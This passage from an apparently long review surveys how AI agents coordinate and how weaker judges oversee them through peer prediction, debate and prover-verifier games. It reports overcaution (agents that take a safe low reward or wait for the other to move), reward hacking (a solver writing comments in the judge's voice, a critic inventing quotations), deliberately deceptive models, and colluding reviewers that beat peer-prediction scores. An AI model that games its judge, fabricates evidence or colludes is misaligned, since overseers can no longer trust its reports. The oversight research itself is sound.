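| Choosing the same cell in a grid | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The principles clearly helped in Cat and Dog. The gains in the next two games are small compared with the variation between runs. In the last two games, models already agreed by using alphabetical order or an obvious feature of the grid, and the principles discouraged both. So the words in a task can provide a shared convention that an agent trained without language would miss. That convention can also conflict with a better solution. In another version of the card game, the best code conflicts with alphabetical order, and the average fell from 9.48 within one program to 6.48 across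 models.

Models that chose each move directly benefited more from the principles. With the principles, every pairing of models earned exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. When Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.1 Fast with itself, serious failures became rarer in six of the nine games, compared with five for GPT-5.2. Examples of successful play in other games worked less reliably than the principles.

But the principles also made agents too cautious. Over ten rounds, two players can try a code, see whether the first guess was right, and then keep or reverse the code for the other nine. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points this way. With them, the pairs took the safe 5 points every round and earned 50. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it at once. The principles raised the failure rate from 14 to 30 per cent because each player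 waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to write the principles, which found a shorter version that brought modest gains with models not used in the search.

Ruth's assistant should probably state things plainly to a new partner, even when that takes longer, and then, as the conversation goes on, rely on what the two have established. Neither off-belief learning nor these principles teaches it when to switch.

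### Copies that cannot talk

Agents that run on the same model might coordinate by predicting each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 13 models. Copies of one model played a single round without communicating, knowing that every player used the same model. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction for players who choose independently.

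Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the equilibrium in almost every kind. The other 11 models, all open models with at most 14 billion parameters, gained less. They did best when both players had to choose the same action, since copies tend to find the same option obvious. When the players had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, which is worse than choosing at random, even though the test let them answer with probabilities. Two copies of an assistant that need to take different slots can reason the same way and pick the same one.

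Scores also dropped in larger groups. In games between two teams of two or three agents, most open models scored below the equilibrium, and nearly all did when they had three actions to choose from. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so the result may not hold for them.

These tests measure self-play, and the same games would be harder with unfamiliar partners. The results are still consistent with GPT-5.2's failure with its own copy in Cat and Dog. In a matching game, both copies face the same question and need only give the same answer, but in Cat and Dog one copy has to choose a signal and the other has to interpret it, so they must agree on what each signal means.

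### Whether simulated people predict real ones

Cross-play between AI agents is easier to run than tests with people, but it can mislead. In the 2020 Hanabi study, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. On matched decks, the other-play agent did better in 15 cases, tied in two and did worse in three. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training, so its success with separately trained agents did not carry over to people. Rankings can even reverse with human partners, as they did for the jointly and one-sidedly rewarded models in Deal or No Deal.

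Many developers now use language models to simulate human users, and two 2026 studies compared these simulators with real users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all dealing with the same service agent on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and were rarely confused, and when the agent made a mistake they changed course without objecting, whereas people tended to push back. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger general models were not reliably better simulators.

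Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the tasks too easy and inflate the agent's success rate. But their figures suggest that success is easier to simulate than behaviour. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with the best-calibrated simulator differed from its rate with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. For the other simulators in the main comparison, the difference ranged from 10 to 22 points.

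GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale. τ-bench's automatic check of the final database had little connection with how people rated the service. A developer who trained an agent on either GPT-5.1's ratings or the database check would miss much of what users liked or disliked.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with people. They ran retail tasks five times each with a simulated user and chose 18, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent's average in simulation was therefore 50 per cent, close to the 45.2 per cent it achieved with people in the United States. But with people it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the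 time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

The agent also completed fewer tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent) than for speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent). The simulation was less accurate for the first group too, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the second.

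Neither study trained an agent on simulated users and then tested it on people. Customer service also involves much less conflict of interest than negotiation, where a simulator's excessive cooperation would probably matter more. An assistant trained with partners who volunteer all their information would have little incentive to learn to ask questions.

Developers could handle this as Lin and colleagues handled their predictor of experiments, by training mostly in simulation and testing the policy with a few real people. They would need to recruit people from the groups that the simulation predicts worst, and repeat the tests as the policy changes.

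## Scoring agents by comparing or opposing their answers

Tests with real people help only when somebody knows the right result. An airline customer knows whether the flight changed, but perhaps nobody, including the two sides, knows whether an agreement is good for both. When researchers can't rely on a single judge, they have three main ways to get a score from several agents. Peer prediction rewards an agent according to how its report relates to another agent's. Debate rewards the agent that persuades a weaker judge. Prover-verifier training rewards solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

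### Paying reviewers to match each other

Suppose two AI reviewers read proposed agreements and label each one good or bad. Half of the agreements are good, each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and one reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The developer doesn't know the right labels but can see whether the two labels match. Honest reviewers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

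$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If every match earns a reward of 1, honest reviewers average 0.68, while two reviewers that call everything good without reading it get 1. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original 2005 method has a similar weakness. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), honesty is only one of its stable outcomes, and uninformative reports can earn at least as much.

The usual fix is to deduct the matches that would happen anyway. The mechanism compares the first reviewer's label for one unrelated agreement with the second reviewer's label for another, and deducts 1 if the labels are the same. Honest labels for unrelated agreements match half the time, so honest reviewers earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Reviewers that label everything good also match on unrelated agreements, so they earn nothing. More accurate reviewing raises the reward. If one reviewer improves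 from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, both earn 0.24.

| What both reviewers do | Paid 1 per match | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always say good | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Call the longer half of the agreements good | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's two-label version to any number of labels. It proves that no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting, and that honest reporting scores strictly higher than reporting without looking at the task.

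The last two rows of the table show cases that such a guarantee doesn't rule out. Reviewers that both invert their labels score as high as honest ones, because matches can't show which label means good. The length rule is a worse problem because it scores nearly three times as high as honesty. The proof doesn't cover this rule because it assumes that each reviewer has only its own impression of an agreement's quality. The sum of 0.18 also assumes that the reviewers make independent errors and don't collude.

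Copies of one model fit these assumptions poorly. They have the same habits, so they can settle on the same irrelevant rule without communicating. They also tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers were right about the same 80 per cent of agreements and wrong about the same 20 per cent, they would always match and earn 0.50, despite being no more accurate than the independent pair.

The newest mechanisms score answers other than labels. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes one that pays reviewers for ranking several options alike. The payment is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of options that two reviewers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one reviewer ranks Ruth and Tomas's slots 11:00, 14:00, 9:00, 16:00 and another swaps the first two, they agree on five of the six pairs and earn (5 − 1)/6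 = 0.67. Under common statistical models of how rankings vary, honest ranking earns the most among strategies that ignore the order in which the options are listed. Language models may use that order, since they already fall back on alphabetical order to match each other in coordination games. The paper tests the mechanism on synthetic rankings and a survey of sushi preferences.

### Peer prediction as a training reward

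Two long answers rarely match word for word, so Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how well one answer predicts another. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model $t$'s answer is, then estimates it again after reading model $s$'s answer. Model $s$ earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

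If reading $A_s$ doubles the expert's estimate, $s$ earns log 2, or about 0.69. The expert does not have to determine which answer is right, so it can be far weaker than the models it scores.

To test this as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it recovered more than when a 7-billion-parameter judge chose the better answers. The same training barely changed an undamaged model, which suggests that it brings out knowledge already in the model.

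Qiu and colleagues found that a model judge did worse than guessing when the models trying to deceive it were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was a hundredfold. They think this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more. But the advantage depends on this gap. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction's scores for single answers correlated negatively with correctness (−0.16), while the scores of a judge of the same size correlated positively (0.24).

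The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether a deal is good probably has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics. Collusion can also make deceptive models score higher than honest ones. In groups of four scored by the 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once at least two of the models were deceptive. A much smaller expert still gave honest models higher scores when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

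*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used a different mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as the reward in GRPO. A model answers a true-or-false question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what percentage of the answers will be "true". An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of the answers are "false" and the typical prediction was 20 per cent. Each "false" scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while each "true" scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

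Mytsyk and colleagues tried to stop a 3-billion-parameter model from giving in to users who state a wrong opinion. The share of answers that changed under such pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Rewarding correct answers directly worked about as well, though the test had only 100 questions and they trained each version once. If all 64 answers and predictions agree completely, every answer earns zero and GRPO makes no update, and two of their runs got stuck in that state.

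In their theory, the "truth" that the reward encourages is the model's own belief. The reward can therefore teach a mediator not to side with whichever party is more insistent, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about what is good for the parties.

### How often models share their mistakes

Asking the same model again is a poor check on its answer because it may repeat the same error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further answers from the same model repeated the original error in four of the nine DeepSeek cases examined and two of the eight Claude Sonnet cases.

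Using different models helps less than it might because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

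Agreement between models is still good evidence on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science questions, and two of those six were not genuine shared errors. The other four came from shared conventions, such as a standard way of reporting a chemical quantity. When 12 agents scored each other's answers in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both tests have known right answers, which a model that knows the subject can find without help. On tasks about agreements between people, the models may have only shared conventions about what a good deal looks like, and their consensus would then mostly reflect those conventions.

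### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents through self-play in a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. In OpenAI's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday. A person can't easily tell whether that is the best choice, but a second agent can contest it and narrow the dispute to a point the person can check.

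In early training experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so their usefulness was almost guaranteed by the setup. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the judge answered questions about a short story but could see only the passages that the debaters quoted.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the judge saw everything. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver,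 it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent when the answer key set the reward, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. After the peak, accuracy stayed about the same with debate but fell with the judge alone. This result is more useful because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training.

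The critic found its own ways to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They had instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for attacks, so it learned to nitpick correct solutions too. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a chance to reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them. Theory suggests that this could be harmful, since Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, showed that a few errors by the judge can lead to a large error in what a model learns.

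Researchers haven't settled whether the critic also has to train. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on coding and formal proofs, but selecting the strongest criticisms instead of typical ones added almost nothing. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions and much weaker optimisation than real training, so its solver may never have learned to get past an ordinary critic.

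A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five stronger models with weaker judges on coding and logic puzzles. Debate made the judge's labels clearly more accurate for three pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers, and made no difference for the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This rule is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

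Debate seems to help people more than it helps weaker models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific developments, choosing participants so that about half started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while talking to one AI adviser that argued for a single answer didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

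Panels of model judges had the same trouble as peer reviewers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but it didn't help panels of copies of the same model.

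### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A prover-verifier game trains a prover model to write solutions that a smaller checker model can verify. In its helpful role, the prover tries to write a correct solution that the checker accepts, and in its sneaky role, it tries to get a wrong one accepted. The checker learns from an answer key to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the process repeats. Ideally, the checker ends up accepting every correct solution the helpful prover writes and rejecting any wrong solution.

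In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way on grade-school maths. It solved 60 per cent of the problems, against 80 per cent for a model trained only to be right, a loss they called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by training one model to solve problems, freezing it, and then training a second to rewrite its solutions so that the checker could follow them, without changing the answers. The pair solved 56.9 per cent of the test problems, against 57.0 for the solver alone and 22.3 for a single model trained to do both. The sneaky model also took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, which suggests that the checker had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

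*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the idea to a team in which one agent searches for evidence and another writes the answer. It adds noise to the evidence instead of training a sneaky searcher.

This is the least suitable of the three methods when nobody knows the answer, because the checker needs an answer key to learn from. It uses known answers to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, and a developer can only hope that the model will do the same on other tasks.

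### Is the agreement good for both sides?

Suppose Ruth's and Tomas's assistants propose that Ruth and Tomas meet every Tuesday at 11:00 and that Tomas send his figures by the Friday before. Tomas can't keep this agreement because the accounting system releases those figures on Mondays. The release day is on the fourth page of a document that both assistants have, but nothing in the conversation shows the problem.

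Peer prediction would discourage a reviewer from reporting this. Suppose reviewers call half of all agreements bad, and one reviewer finds the release date and thinks the other reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. After subtracting how often reviewers give each answer, "bad" scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 on average and "good" scores 0.20. The Bayesian Truth Serum does better here. If the group predicted that 5 per cent of reviewers would say "bad" and 10 of 64 do, each of the ten scores log(0.156/0.05) = 1.14. But ten copies of a model that all raised the same unfounded objection would score just as much.

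Debate is well suited to exposing this flaw. A critic rewarded for defeating the proposal has a strong incentive to read as far as page four, and the judge can quickly check the date. Elasky and colleagues describe this situation, in which the critic makes a claim the judge can verify.

The critic might also object that 11:00 favours Ruth. The other side could reply that the Nash rule picks 11:00, and the critic could answer that equal shares would mean 14:00. Both claims are correct, so neither side has an error to expose, and the judge's verdict chooses a rule. Training on such verdicts would teach the debaters which rule the judge prefers and how to appeal to that preference. Kenton and colleagues say that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective truth. If Ruth and Tomas chose a rule beforehand, debate could help apply it.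 For example, a critic could point out that Tomas rated 14:00 at zero but has accepted it for his last five meetings.

Prover-verifier training could make the agreement easier for Ruth and Tomas to check themselves. A developer could invent negotiations, so that it knows everyone's ratings, and train the checker on them. The assistants would learn to explain their proposals in a form that a weaker reader can verify, such as a list of what each side gains and gives up and what each promise depends on. Such a list would probably have included the release date. But the checker would judge agreements by the ratings and the rule that the developer had invented.

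Like a single judge, all three methods can only forecast whether Tomas will send the figures once the date is fixed, and adding more forecasters helps little if they are language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The average of $n$ equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation $\rho$ is as accurate as the average of

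$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Checking some answers against real results can help more than adding reviewers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied a simpler scheme that sometimes rewards reviewers for matching a trusted evaluation and otherwise gives them a fixed payment. It gave stronger guarantees of honesty than many peer-prediction mechanisms and needed fewer trusted evaluations. If a developer followed up one agreement in ten after three months and paid 1 for a correct label, a reviewer that is right 80 per cent of the time would earn 0.08 per agreement from the checks, and one that always says good would earn 0.05, whatever the other reviewers did. The developer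 would have to choose the agreements at random and hide the choice from the reviewers, who could otherwise learn to be careful only with the agreements that are checked.
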